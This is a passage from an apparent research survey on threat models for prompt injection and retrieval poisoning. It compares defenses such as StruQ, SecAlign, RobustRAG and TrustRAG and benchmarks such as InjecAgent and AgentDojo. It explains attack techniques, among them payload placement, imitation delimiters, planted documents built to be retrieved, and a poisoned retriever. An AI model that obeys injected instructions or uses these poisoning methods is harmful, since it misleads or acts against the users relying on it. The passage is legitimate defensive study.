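A job applicant writes the entire résumé and can put a payload anywhere in it, whereas a hotel guest can only append a review to somebody else's page. Both fit the definition, but most experiments model an attacker who, like the guest, can only append text. As with suffix jailbreaks, this restriction is usually the experimenter's choice rather than a limit of the situation being modeled.

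Three papers with the same first author show how the stated control and the tested control can differ. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet, et al., 2024) lets the attacker modify the data in any way, but puts the payload at the end in training and in its main tests, on the grounds that this location favors the attacker most. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri, et al., 2024) lets the attacker insert an instruction of any length and also places it at the end, except in one additional test. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov, et al., 2025) allows insertion and modification, and tests payloads at both ends and in the middle.

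Full control of the field can also make it unclear what a correct answer would be. *RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker full control of the context that accompanies the user's instruction, and defines a correct response as one that follows the instruction using this context with the adversarial part removed. If the attacker wrote the whole context, nothing may be left to use. A user who asks for a summary of a hostile web page presumably wants to know what the page says, including that it contains a command. The definition works best when the attacker adds to text that someone else wrote.

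A threat model also has to say which message holds the field. The role names don't settle this, as four tests from these papers show:

| Test | Role of the trusted instruction | Role of the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Jia and colleagues on GPT-4 | System | User |
| SecAlign on Llama 3 | System | User |
| The SecAlign team's test of GPT-4o mini | User | Tool |
| Meta-SecAlign | User | Input, a role added for this purpose |

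"The attacker controls the user message" is true only of the first two rows. Putting web pages in the user messages of a model trained under the last arrangement would give the attacker the position of the trusted user.

### Repeating the instruction after the data

One simple defense, called sandwiching, repeats the instruction after the data, so the model reads roughly sᵗ ⊕ x̃ ⊕ sᵗ. The payload is then no longer the last instruction before the reply. This works the same way whether the attacker appends to the field or controls all of it, but it requires that no attacker text follow the second copy. An application may break this requirement if it later adds another document after the repeated instruction.

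On GPT-4 in 2023, sandwiching lowered the average score of the combined attack from about 0.75 to 0.46. It also lowered GPT-4's summarization score when there was no attack from 0.38 to 0.24, because the model treated the added reminder as part of the text and summarized it too.

Results on open models vary. Chen, Piet and colleagues found that a reminder after the data cut the success rate of their strongest handwritten attack on Llama-7B from 96% to 39%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues measured success rates of 55% with sandwiching and 51% without it, using the most successful of several handwritten attacks in each case. In February 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 36% to 58% for handwritten attacks on three open models with sandwiching, compared with 58% to 77% without a defense. Sandwiching did reduce the success rate on Llama 3 8B, one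 of the three. Liu, Zhang and colleagues put payloads at random positions, whereas Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues put them at the end. This difference may explain the disagreement, but the attacks also differed in other ways.

### Marking the data

Hines and colleagues (2024) proposed a family of techniques called spotlighting, in which the application changes how the data looks and tells the model that text that looks this way never contains instructions. The simplest version puts a delimiter on each side of the data. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout the text, for instance between words. Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as Base64, which the model must decode as it reads.

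A delimiter defense depends on whether the attacker can write the closing delimiter. If it is always three quotation marks, anybody can type it and make the rest of the payload appear to lie outside the data. A random string prevents this if the application chooses a new one for each request. Eight lowercase letters give 26⁸ (about 209 billion) possibilities, so an attacker who has to plant the text beforehand cannot realistically guess the right one. Datamarking and encoding rely less on secrecy, because the application transforms everything in the field, wherever the attacker put the payload.

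All three versions require the application to identify which text is data when it builds the prompt, so they don't cover a web page that the user pasted into the request.

StruQ tested only fixed quotation marks, which lowered the attack success rate from 96% to 85%. Liu, Jia and colleagues also tried XML tags and random sequences, but quotation marks were their default. On GPT-4, these lowered the combined attack's average score to about 0.48, but they also lowered the model's score on grammar correction without an attack from 0.48 to zero. These results are evidence against quotation marks, but they provide little evidence about datamarking or encoding.

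### Separate channels with a filtered boundary

StruQ replaces the single prompt with an interface that accepts the instruction and the data separately. A program called the front end joins them with delimiters made of reserved tokens. It also deletes the text of these delimiters from the data, repeating the deletion until none remains, because removing one delimiter can bring together the two halves of another.

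The designers then train a model to follow instructions in the first part and ignore them in the second. Half of the training examples are ordinary. In a quarter, the data ends with a second instruction. In the remaining quarter, the data also includes imitation delimiters and a made-up answer to the first instruction, placed before the second instruction. Examples without a data part stay unchanged. The target output is always the answer to the real instruction.

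StruQ's filter and its training deal with different kinds of control. A payload with a false answer and the genuine delimiters succeeded 96% of the time against an undefended Llama-7B but never against StruQ, because the filter removes the delimiters. Chen, Piet and colleagues write that the attack would be effective without the filter. They also tried delimiters that were slightly wrong, for instance in capitalization or spelling. These succeeded between 61% and 93% of the time against undefended models. Most of the variants passed StruQ's filter, but they succeeded at most 1% of the time because the training had taught the model to disregard them.

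With the filter in place, versions that used ordinary text for some or all of the delimiters also held the same attacks to a 1% success rate, so reserved tokens are not essential. The attacker must be unable to write the boundary, which an application can ensure by using reserved tokens or by deleting delimiters from the text. Because the filter is part of the application, someone who downloads the trained model and writes a new front end without the filter has a weaker defense than the one in the paper.

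StruQ was also much weaker against payloads optimized by a search program. GCG, the suffix search used in jailbreak work, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama-7B. The attacker controlled the same region, with the same boundary, as before, but now knew the model's weights and used more computation.

### Training against the wrong answer

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training objective. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer but never shows the model which answer to avoid. A model can produce so many possible texts that making one of them more likely hardly affects another. SecAlign therefore trains on triples: an input x that contains an injection, the answer y_w to the real instruction, and the answer y_l to the injected one. It minimizes

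L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the right answer becomes more likely relative to the original model, and when the wrong answer, which responds to the injection, becomes less likely. In experiments on Llama-7B, StruQ's training lowered the average log probability of the wrong answer to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300.

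In the main tests of SecAlign, handwritten attacks never succeeded, and the strongest optimized attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded 8% of the time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues later measured higher success rates on three models defended with SecAlign, with 4% to 15% for handwritten attacks and 42% to 50% for GCG.

Like StruQ, SecAlign uses special delimiters as the boundary of trust and a filter that removes special tokens from the data, according to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which attacks both defenses. Meta-SecAlign relies on the software library that applies the chat template to enforce this boundary. Under its threat model, the attacker cannot change this library or any message's role, and text in the input role cannot escape into a trusted one. The attacker may still write imitation delimiters, and the tests include some.

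The scoring rule also limits what the 0% attack success rate shows. In the main SecAlign tests, the payload asks for a particular word, and an attack counts as successful only if the reply begins with that word. A reply that first completes the user's task and then obeys the payload counts as safe. Meta-SecAlign's definition counts an attack as successful even if the system also completes the user's task.

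### Where the payload sits

An additional test in the SecAlign paper measures the effect of position by placing the payload at the start, in the middle or at the end of the data. It uses SEP, a benchmark of about 9,100 cases, each with a different injected task. The model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the attack includes an instruction to disregard earlier instructions.

| Payload position | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign | Share of successes remaining under SecAlign |
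|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 54.7% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 20% |
| Middle | 39.5% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 9% |
| End | 64.0% | 0.1% | 6.5% | 10% |

StruQ's rates are lower partly because its answers are poor. In a comparison of answer quality where 50% means parity with the undefended model, StruQ scored 18.9% and SecAlign 46.6%.

Without a defense, injections succeed most often at the end of the field, which supports the usual reason for testing there. With SecAlign, they succeed most often at the start, because its training placed every payload at the end. An attacker who can only append succeeds 6.5% of the time, while one who owns the field can inject at the start and succeed 11.0% of the time. If the owner can try all three positions separately, the chance that at least one attempt works is between 11.0% and 21.1%, where the upper bound is the sum of the three rates. The success rate against the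 same defended model therefore depends on which operations and positions the threat model allows.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that training only on payloads at the end also taught a larger model to ignore whatever instruction came last in the final message. This rule works for every such training example, but when a system message comes first and the user's request second, the model ignores the user. On the AgentDojo benchmark, such a model had an attack success rate of 0% but completed only 15.5% of legitimate tasks. Placing about half of the training payloads at the start instead raised task completion to 84.5%. A reader who saw only the attack success rates would have preferred the badly trained model.

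Meta-SecAlign uses the mixed positions, along with training answers that the model itself generated before the defense was added. The paper also tested the middle of the field, which the training had not covered, using 11,000 news articles. Another model inserted two to ten paraphrases of the same command into each article. The attack succeeded 52.9% of the time against the undefended 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.0% of the time against the defended version. This is good evidence that the defense doesn't depend on the two positions used in training, although all the payloads shared one simple goal. The paper did not test separate injections that reinforce one another across several messages, and GCG still succeeded 47.1% of the time against the defended model.

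Some of Meta-SecAlign's other figures combine positions. On SEP, it counts a case as a success if any of six versions of the attack works, some with the payload before the data and some with it after. Its 4.0% is therefore for an attacker with six attempts and isn't directly comparable to the 6.5% in the table, which is for one attempt at one position on a smaller model.

### Ranking instructions by role

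StruQ has one trusted channel and one untrusted channel. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI generalized this to several levels, which they called the instruction hierarchy. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe its first form as ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above data such as tool outputs. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

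This rule does not cover instructions that don't conflict. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email also asks the reader to translate its last sentence. The model can do both. The ranking in OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, which the company restated in 2026, covers this case in principle because it gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority of their own.

Tests of models trained this way have produced very different attack success rates. The SecAlign team measured 1% on GPT-4o mini with one handwritten attack, when the data arrived as a tool result. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues also supplied the data as a tool result to GPT-5 and measured 1.0% on a set of 208 cases that all used one payload, but 52.6% on SEP. An attack on the 208 cases counts only if the reply begins with the attacker's word, while SEP counts an attack if a telltale word appears anywhere in the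 reply. Many of SEP's injected tasks are also harmless additions to the user's task, much like the translation request, which may be why the model carries them out. On agent tasks with harmful goals, GPT-5 almost never followed the payload. The testers warn that hosted systems may contain hidden defenses, so these figures measure the whole product, not only the model's training.

Even a model that applies the ranking perfectly gives a stranger's email the user's authority if the application places it in a user message.

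### Whether training teaches roles at all

In both the training and all these evaluations, the hostile text appears only in the untrusted part. A model could therefore score well by learning what attacks look like, without learning where they come from. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish these two explanations for a high score.

In each of 50 test cases, a system message describes an assistant, such as a financial adviser, and specifies which requests it must refuse. The user then makes one of those requests. In one version, the user's message also contains a sentence telling the model to drop the restrictions. In the other, the same sentence is at the end of the system message, where it has the developer's authority. A model that accounts for roles should refuse less often in the second version.

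| Model | Refusals with the sentence in the user message | Refusals with the sentence in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after hierarchy-style training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

With ten responses to each case, the two figures for the trained model differ by only three responses in 500. The training had made the model less sensitive to roles. It had apparently learned to refuse whenever the sentence appeared, whoever wrote it. The ideal figure for the right-hand column isn't obvious, since a system message that sets a rule and then cancels it is confusing. But under a threat model that covered only the user message, the trained model would have looked almost perfect.

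For their main experiments, Wang, Jiang and colleagues removed attacks from the training data. They built about 2,300 examples in which a system message sets a task and the user's message could be read either as data for that task or as a separate request. The correct response always treats the user's message as data. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these examples and tested it on attacks collected from online games, where players try to extract a secret prompt or get past a password check. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 10% or less to between 33% and 90%, depending on the collection.

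The researchers found the first shortcut through one of the remaining failures, in which the model obeyed a user's request for a grammar check, a type of task that had appeared in system messages during training. To test whether the model was recognizing types of tasks, they swapped the system and user text in their validation examples. A model that used the roles should have changed its answers, but the answers stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to the password attacks, the hardest collection, from 33% to 72%.

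The retrained model had a second shortcut of giving authority to text near the start of the context. Developers often begin a system message with general remarks before they state the task. Resistance fell sharply when the researchers inserted such remarks before the main instruction, but much less when they inserted them after it. In a simplified test where they could read the model's score for each possible next word, the first insertion cut its accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

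The content of the remarks could also have caused the effect, not just distance from the start. The researchers therefore repeated the test with meaningless filler such as line breaks. They also tried altering only the position IDs, the numbers that encode each token's position. Both changes had the same effect, and it grew with distance. In these tests the attacker's text and its place in the user message stayed the same, and only the developer's arrangement of the trusted text changed.

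The proposed remedy also uses position IDs. If the last system token has number k, the first user token normally has number k + 1. The researchers gave it k + 1 + d instead, with d set to 256 or 512, kept the order within each message, and trained the model with this gap. Unlike a delimiter, the numbering affects every token in the message, and an attacker cannot imitate it by typing. With the original training examples, Llama resisted 62% of prompt-extraction attacks, up from 33%, and Gemma-2-9B resisted 92%, up from 70%. Accuracy on honest password checks stayed within two percentage points of ordinary training.

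Other results were weaker. Resistance to the password attacks rose only from 33% to 37% on Llama and from 37% to 50% on Gemma, and on one of the easier collections Llama's resistance fell from 90% to 85%. Against the password attacks on Llama, the swapped training examples helped far more than the gap did. Wang, Jiang and colleagues plausibly argue that patching shortcuts one at a time never ends, but their own method also leaves many attacks working. They tested only two roles, on models of eight and nine billion parameters, and had to add a system role to Gemma's template. The method also requires retraining the model and controlling how it numbers tokens, which an ordinary API customer cannot do.

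The wording of the trusted instruction also affects whether attacks succeed. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, ran 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B for each of six instruction templates that set the same task, judging whether a text is positive or negative. With one of the weaker templates, 265 of the attacks (53%) succeeded, while none succeeded with the two strongest. The threat model was the same for all six templates, and the attacker could not write any part of them.

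## Stating control over retrieved documents in retrieval poisoning work

In most prompt injection experiments, the experimenter chooses the document that the model will read. Many real systems search for their documents instead. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever searches a collection, such as a company's files or a copy of Wikipedia, and puts the passages most relevant to the user's question into the context. An agent's saved notes are also such a collection if the agent searches them later. A planted document reaches the context only if the retriever selects it.

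Some papers count the documents that the attacker plants in the collection, while others count the planted passages among those retrieved. These numbers can be very different for the same attack, so a defense proven to withstand one planted passage among those retrieved may fail against an attacker who plants five documents.

### From the collection to the context

When a document enters the collection, the system usually cuts it into passages of limited length, also called chunks. A small model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, which the system stores in an index. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and finds the k passages with the most similar vectors. It puts these passages into the prompt with the question, and the language model writes an answer.

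Let D be the passages in the collection, q the question, and R_k(q; D) the k passages that score highest for it. An attacker who adds a set Γ of N passages changes the retrieved set to R_k(q; D ∪ Γ). If r is the number of planted passages in this set, all that follows from N is

0 ≤ r ≤ min(N, k)

The answer depends on r and on the content of the planted passages and the other k − r passages. It depends on N only through r.

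### Counting planted documents

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, let the attacker plant N texts for each target question, usually five. The attacker chooses the question and a wrong answer in advance. They cannot read the collection, and they cannot query or inspect the language model. In the white-box version they know the retriever's parameters, and in the black-box version they have no access to the retriever either. The grant is

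collection: (attacker; insert whole texts; 5 per target question; rank determined by the retriever)

plus knowledge of the question's exact wording.

A planted text must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that it ranks among the top k retrieved texts. The generation condition is that it leads the model to give the attacker's answer, which Zou, Geng and colleagues check by giving the model that text as its only context. They write a separate part of the text for each condition. In the black-box version, the retrieval part is a copy of the target question, because no other text is more similar to it.

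They also tested each part alone on Natural Questions (NQ), a standard set of factual questions. The collection held 2.7 million unpoisoned texts, the retriever returned five texts per question (k = 5), and the model was Google's PaLM 2. Copies of the question filled all five places but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The false claims alone filled 48% of the places and produced the attacker's answer 69% of the time. Together, the two parts filled 96% of the places and succeeded 97% of the time.

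Success also depended on r. The attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text among the five retrieved, 76% of the time with two, and every time with five. Two texts are still a minority of five, so the undefended model was clearly not just following the majority of the retrieved texts.

### Counting retrieved passages

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, state the budget after retrieval. Their attacker controls k′ of the k retrieved passages, including their rank:

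retrieved passages: (attacker; write all; k′ of k passages; any rank)

Most of their experiments set k to 10 and k′ to 1. This attacker knows the defense, the model's weights, the collection and the question, which is much more than the PoisonedRAG attacker knows, but controls only one of the ten retrieved documents. Xiang and colleagues justify the small number with the example of web search, where the defender trusts the search engine and an attacker is unlikely to control all the top pages. That is plausible for a popular question on a large search engine, but less so for an obscure question or for a company wiki that every employee can edit.

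Their defense, RobustRAG, uses a strategy called isolate-then-aggregate. It runs the model separately on each passage, or on small groups of passages, so a planted passage can affect only its own group's answer. It then combines the answers in a way that limits each one's influence. For multiple-choice questions, this is a majority vote.

Suppose k is 5 and the question is when a bridge opened. Honest passages give 1932, and planted passages give 1923. If every honest passage contains the date, one planted passage loses the vote 4 to 1, and three win 3 to 2. But searches also return passages that don't answer the question, and the model abstains on those. In the right-hand column below, only the two highest-ranked honest passages contain the date.

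| Planted passages among the five | Votes for 1932 and 1923, all honest passages useful | Votes for 1932 and 1923, two honest passages useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–0 | 2–0 |
| 1 | 4–1 | 2–1 |
| 2 | 3–2 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| 5 | 0–5 | 0–5 |

The certificate counts the votes of the k − k′ highest-ranked honest passages, which remain in the context whatever the attacker inserts. If the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more than k′ votes, no set of k′ planted passages can change the result. In the middle column, the lead is three votes for k′ = 2, which is enough, but only two votes for k′ = 3, which is too few. As with erase-and-check, computing the certificate doesn't require running any attack.

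The rule assumes that the attacker injects passages, which push out the lowest-ranked honest ones. Xiang and colleagues treat modification, where the attacker rewrites passages already among the top k, as a separate case. In the right-hand column, one injected passage loses 2 to 1. An attacker who instead rewrites one of the two useful passages gets a 1 to 1 tie with the same budget.

Written answers are harder to count, because "1932" and "it opened in 1932" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each isolated answer, keeps those that occur in enough answers, and asks the model to answer from the keywords alone. Another adds up the probabilities the isolated runs assign to each possible next token. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

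Using Mistral-7B, a small open model, RobustRAG answered 81% of multiple-choice questions correctly without an attack. It guaranteed a correct answer to 71% of the questions, whatever a single planted passage contained. For questions with short written answers, it answered 53% to 71% correctly without an attack and guaranteed a correct answer to 26% to 38%. That guaranteed share dropped to zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

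The published certificate for the keyword version has a gap. With the settings for short answers, a keyword survives if it occurs in at least 20% of the answers, or in three answers if that is fewer. If four honest passages and one planted passage produce answers, one occurrence is enough, so a word found only in the planted passage's answer survives. The certification algorithm checks only words from honest answers, so it misses this case. The keyword version's guaranteed shares may therefore be too high for questions with few useful passages. The version that adds up probabilities does not have this problem.

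### Converting one budget into the other

The five texts planted in PoisonedRAG are a far smaller fraction of the 2.7 million in the collection than one passage in ten, but they filled 96% of the places in the context. When they fill all five places, the attacker wins the vote 5–0. A certificate for k′ = 1 does not cover this attacker. It covers an attacker who plants N passages only if N is 1 or something else prevents more than one from being retrieved.

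The defender could retrieve more passages than the attacker has planted. *CtrlRAG* (2025) lists this among the known defenses but notes that N is hard to estimate in practice. Even a good estimate doesn't make an ordinary system safe. When Zou, Geng and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, about 10% of them planted (the same share as in RobustRAG's main experiments), the undefended model still gave the attacker's answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, another standard set.

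Competition from unpoisoned passages also limits r. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using standard question sets and two expanded versions of each that add more passages containing the correct answer. The table shows their results on NQ for PoisonedRAG and for a variant of CorruptRAG, which optimizes the effect of each planted text. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, and k was 5.

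| Collection | PoisonedRAG, places filled | PoisonedRAG, attack success | CorruptRAG, places filled | CorruptRAG, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| Medium expansion | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| Large expansion | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 3% with no change in what the attacker could write. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they measured 62% rather than the original paper's 97% because they used a different language model, as Google has withdrawn PaLM 2.

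The number of planted passages in the context isn't enough to predict the result either. In the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG filled an average of 2.4 of the five places and succeeded 11% of the time, whereas in the original experiments it succeeded 76% of the time with two places. The models differed between the experiments, but the other passages did too. For most questions in the original NQ collection, only one retrieved passage contains the correct answer, while the expanded collections supply several. If only one honest passage is useful, a single planted passage is enough to force a 1–1 tie in a vote. A paper that states a budget of k′ passages therefore also needs to state how many useful honest passages remain.

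Two later studies tested RobustRAG when most of the retrieved passages were planted. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original NQ collection from 62% to 31%. Honest passages made up only 4% of those retrieved, so voting cannot explain much of the improvement, and the model's own knowledge probably played a large part. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), the attacker planted twice as many passages as there were honest ones, and the attack succeeded 76% of the time against RobustRAG. Against the paper's own defense, RAGDefender, the lowest success rate was 5%. The attack was designed specifically to evade RAGDefender, but the test still fell outside RobustRAG's guarantee because planted passages outnumbered honest ones.

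Some newer defense papers state the assumption openly. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages that affect a model's internal state differently from most others. Its proof requires an honest majority among the retrieved passages and a clear enough separation between honest and planted ones. A limit on the number of documents planted in the collection would not by itself guarantee that majority.

Citing another paper's threat model is not enough to specify what the attacker controls. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) allows one to five planted documents for a retrieval set of ten, so the attacker may control anywhere from a tenth to half of the retrieved documents. It attributes its threat model to *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), but assumes the attacker knows the retriever type, the preprocessing steps and the language model's family. In *Confundo*'s main threat model, the attacker knows none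 of these, and *Confundo* plants one text per question by default.

It also matters whether the attacker's control is counted in documents or passages, because a system may split one document into several passages. If the system cuts documents into chunks of 128 tokens, a document of 640 tokens becomes five passages, which could fill all five places. "One planted document" therefore implies k′ = 1 only if the document fits into one chunk.

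### One document, or no knowledge of the question

Several attacks since 2025 use a single document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which allows one planted text per question. Zhang and colleagues evidently allowed more than one in their benchmark, because they report a combined precision and recall score of 0.95 for retrieval. With one planted text among five retrieved texts, that score could not exceed 0.33. The reported score is consistent with five planted texts, so the CorruptRAG figures in the table above are not results for a one-document attacker.

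AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), builds one document around the intent of a known question and gives it a chain of supporting evidence and signs of authority. The document has to compete with legitimate passages without support from other planted texts.

An attacker who can plant fewer documents may have other powers. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), the attacker writes one document, but first sends the system six questions to learn which evidence and sources it relies on, and afterwards sends one more to observe the result. The PoisonedRAG attacker plants five texts but cannot query the language model, so neither attacker is simply weaker than the other. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* makes the comparison easy because it counts both queries and writes and rules out trial-and-error writes.

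Most attacks also rely on the attacker knowing the question, including 10 of the 13 in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The other three respond to a trigger phrase in the question, so the attacker must know or guess part of it. These three also use the retriever's parameters.

Other papers assume the attacker knows less. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) assumes no knowledge of the question, its topic or the collection. *UniC-RAG* (2025) aims one set of planted texts at many questions, and also considers an attacker who prepares the texts on one set of questions and uses them against another. *MIRAGE* (2025) prepares its text with synthetic questions and tests it on held-out real ones, but its attacker knows which fact they want to falsify, which narrows the range of relevant questions. A paper that calls an attack "query-agnostic" should therefore also state what the attacker knows about the subject.

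*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) separately varies the attacker's knowledge of the question, the number of planted documents and the number of questions they target, since earlier experiments often changed these together. It measures what the retriever returns, not what a model does with it.

### Whether the assumed access is realistic

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier experiments gave attackers two advantages that real systems don't. The experiments stored each planted text whole, and users asked the target question in exactly the expected words. In practice, a chunk boundary may separate the part of a text that gets it retrieved from the part that makes the false claim, so neither chunk can do both.

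They tested four earlier attacks on a system that used chunks of 128 tokens and retrieved three passages. AuthChain was the most successful of the four on questions about Harry Potter with Llama3-8B as the model, at 54%. Rephrasing the questions reduced the success of the earlier attacks by a further 40% to 50%. Zou, Geng and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with PoisonedRAG falling from 97% to 87% on NQ when another model rephrased the question, but they planted five texts per question and retrieved five.

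Older attacks succeed less often when an experiment removes their unrealistic advantages, but this does not show that such systems are safe. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to write planted texts that still work after rephrasing and chunking. The attacker had no access to the system and couldn't query it, yet a single text of at most 40 tokens succeeded 88% of the time on the same questions. Rephrasing lowered this by only 7%.

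Search can also be more complicated than the experiments assume. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) notes that researchers often test with exact search, which compares the question with every passage. Large collections tend to use approximate indexes, which examine only some passages, so a planted passage may be missed even if it would have ranked first in an exact search. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) adds a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results before some of them reach the language model. Its attacker appends text to a document already in the collection instead of planting a new one, and that document may rank well even before the attack.

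*DisarmRAG* (2025) argues that poisoning the collection alone is not enough to mislead a RAG system, so it gives the attacker more access. The attacker modifies a retriever to return the attacker's instruction for chosen questions, then publishes it in a public model repository, where a developer may download it. The argument for a small k′ assumes a trusted retriever, and this attack breaks that assumption.

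### False facts and planted instructions

A planted passage can contain a false claim, such as "the bridge opened in 1923", or an instruction to answer "1923". The attacker writes to the same region of the context in both cases and wants the same answer, but the defenses differ. StruQ and SecAlign do not address false claims, because a false claim contains no instruction for the model to ignore. Retrieval is meant to supply claims for the model to use, so a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection can still repeat the wrong date.

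Zhang and colleagues' tests on the original NQ collection show the difference. InstructRAG prompts the model to evaluate passages critically, and AstuteRAG asks it to reconcile them with its own knowledge. TrustRAG first groups similar passages and filters out suspicious ones, then compares the rest with the model's knowledge.

| Defense | Attack success with false facts (PoisonedRAG) | Attack success with planted instructions |
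|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG cut the success of planted instructions by more than half but did little against planted false facts. A team that tested InstructRAG only against planted instructions would overestimate its protection. RobustRAG and TrustRAG worked about equally well against both kinds of attack.

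TrustRAG's low rates come with a drawback that NQ may hide, because a language model can answer many NQ questions without retrieval. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *CamoDocs* that TrustRAG and similar defenses, which discard many passages, lose substantial utility on questions that depend on retrieval. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) questions how much attack success alone can show once a defense is in place. It proposes saving four matched answers for each question, so that evaluators can also see whether a defense introduces errors or changes answers when there is no attack.

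Planted instructions succeed more often than planted false claims in some experiments and less often in others. When Xiang and colleagues planted one passage in ten against an undefended Llama-2 on NQ, an instruction succeeded 93% of the time and a false claim 38%. With Mistral on questions about recent news, the false claim succeeded 80% of the time and the instruction 66%. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments on NQ, instructions succeeded 62% of the time and false claims 97%, but the instructions also made up fewer of the retrieved passages.

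False claims can be hard to recognize by their form. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) observes that several attacks present the false answer as a correction or a recent update, just as an honest correction would be presented. In its tests, a perplexity threshold missed only about 6% of the poison that the researchers had regenerated from an existing attack's template, but perplexity did not reliably detect the attack's original texts. A filter tested only on regenerated text could therefore look much better than it is.

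To counter false claims, the defender needs independent evidence, such as other passages, the model's own knowledge or a record of who may add documents. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests defenses that act after the planted document has entered the collection, so its results don't cover controls on who can add one. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which offers a provable method for combining passages, says it mainly addresses poisoned texts, not prompt injection. It also requires a minimum accuracy so a system cannot score well by refusing every question.

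RobustRAG's vote can limit the effect of malicious instructions as well as false claims, as long as the answer is the system's only output. If the model can send an email while it reads an isolated passage, an instruction in that passage can take effect before the vote.

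## Stating control over tool results and web pages in agent work

A simple retrieval system searches once and answers. An agent calls a tool, reads the result, chooses the next call, and repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, write one step of this loop, for an agent that browses the web, as

a_t = f(o_t, p_u, p_s, H_t)

Here p_s is the system prompt, p_u is the user's request, o_t is the observation at step t, and H_t is the agent's earlier actions, which some agents leave out. The output a_t is the next action, which changes the page and leads to the next observation, o_{t+1}. An attacker who changes o_t can therefore change a_t and so affect what the agent reads for the rest of the task.

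An attacker usually controls only part of the observation o_t. A request for the inbox returns emails from many senders, and a product page combines text from the shop, the seller, reviewers and advertisers. The attacker also depends on the agent to make the call that returns the planted text. A threat model for agents therefore has to specify which part of an observation the attacker writes and what must happen before the agent reads it.

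### Fixed slots in tool results

Early benchmarks for agents settled both points by construction. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, wrote 17 user requests, each of which needs a tool that returns text from outsiders. For each request they prepared a tool result with one slot, in a field that an attacker could plausibly write. When a user asks for reviews of a dentist, the slot is the text of a review, and the reviewer's name and rating are fixed. Putting each of 62 attacker instructions into each slot gives 17 × 62 = 1,054 test cases. The control pattern is

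one field of one tool result: (third party; write all; length not stated; the only result the agent has received)

Zhan and colleagues start their test after the tool call. They assume that the agent has chosen the right tool and received the result, and they check whether it then carries out the attacker's instruction. The test measures how a model reacts to hostile text that has already arrived, but not how often such text would arrive or whether the agent would still finish the user's task. An agent based on GPT-4 obeyed in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the attacker put a fixed sentence before the instruction telling the agent to disregard everything else. The same sentence lowered the rate for Claude 2 from 11% to 3%, although the attacker had the same control.

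Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, criticized this single-turn set-up and let the agent work through the whole task. They built four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank) with slots inside the emails, files and web pages. A program inspects the environment afterwards to see whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved. Within an environment, every user task is paired with every attacker goal:

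40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

In 2024, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents on the benchmark in less than 25% of cases. Researchers still use it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 combinations, in which the payloads sit inside realistic content rather than at the end of a tool's response.

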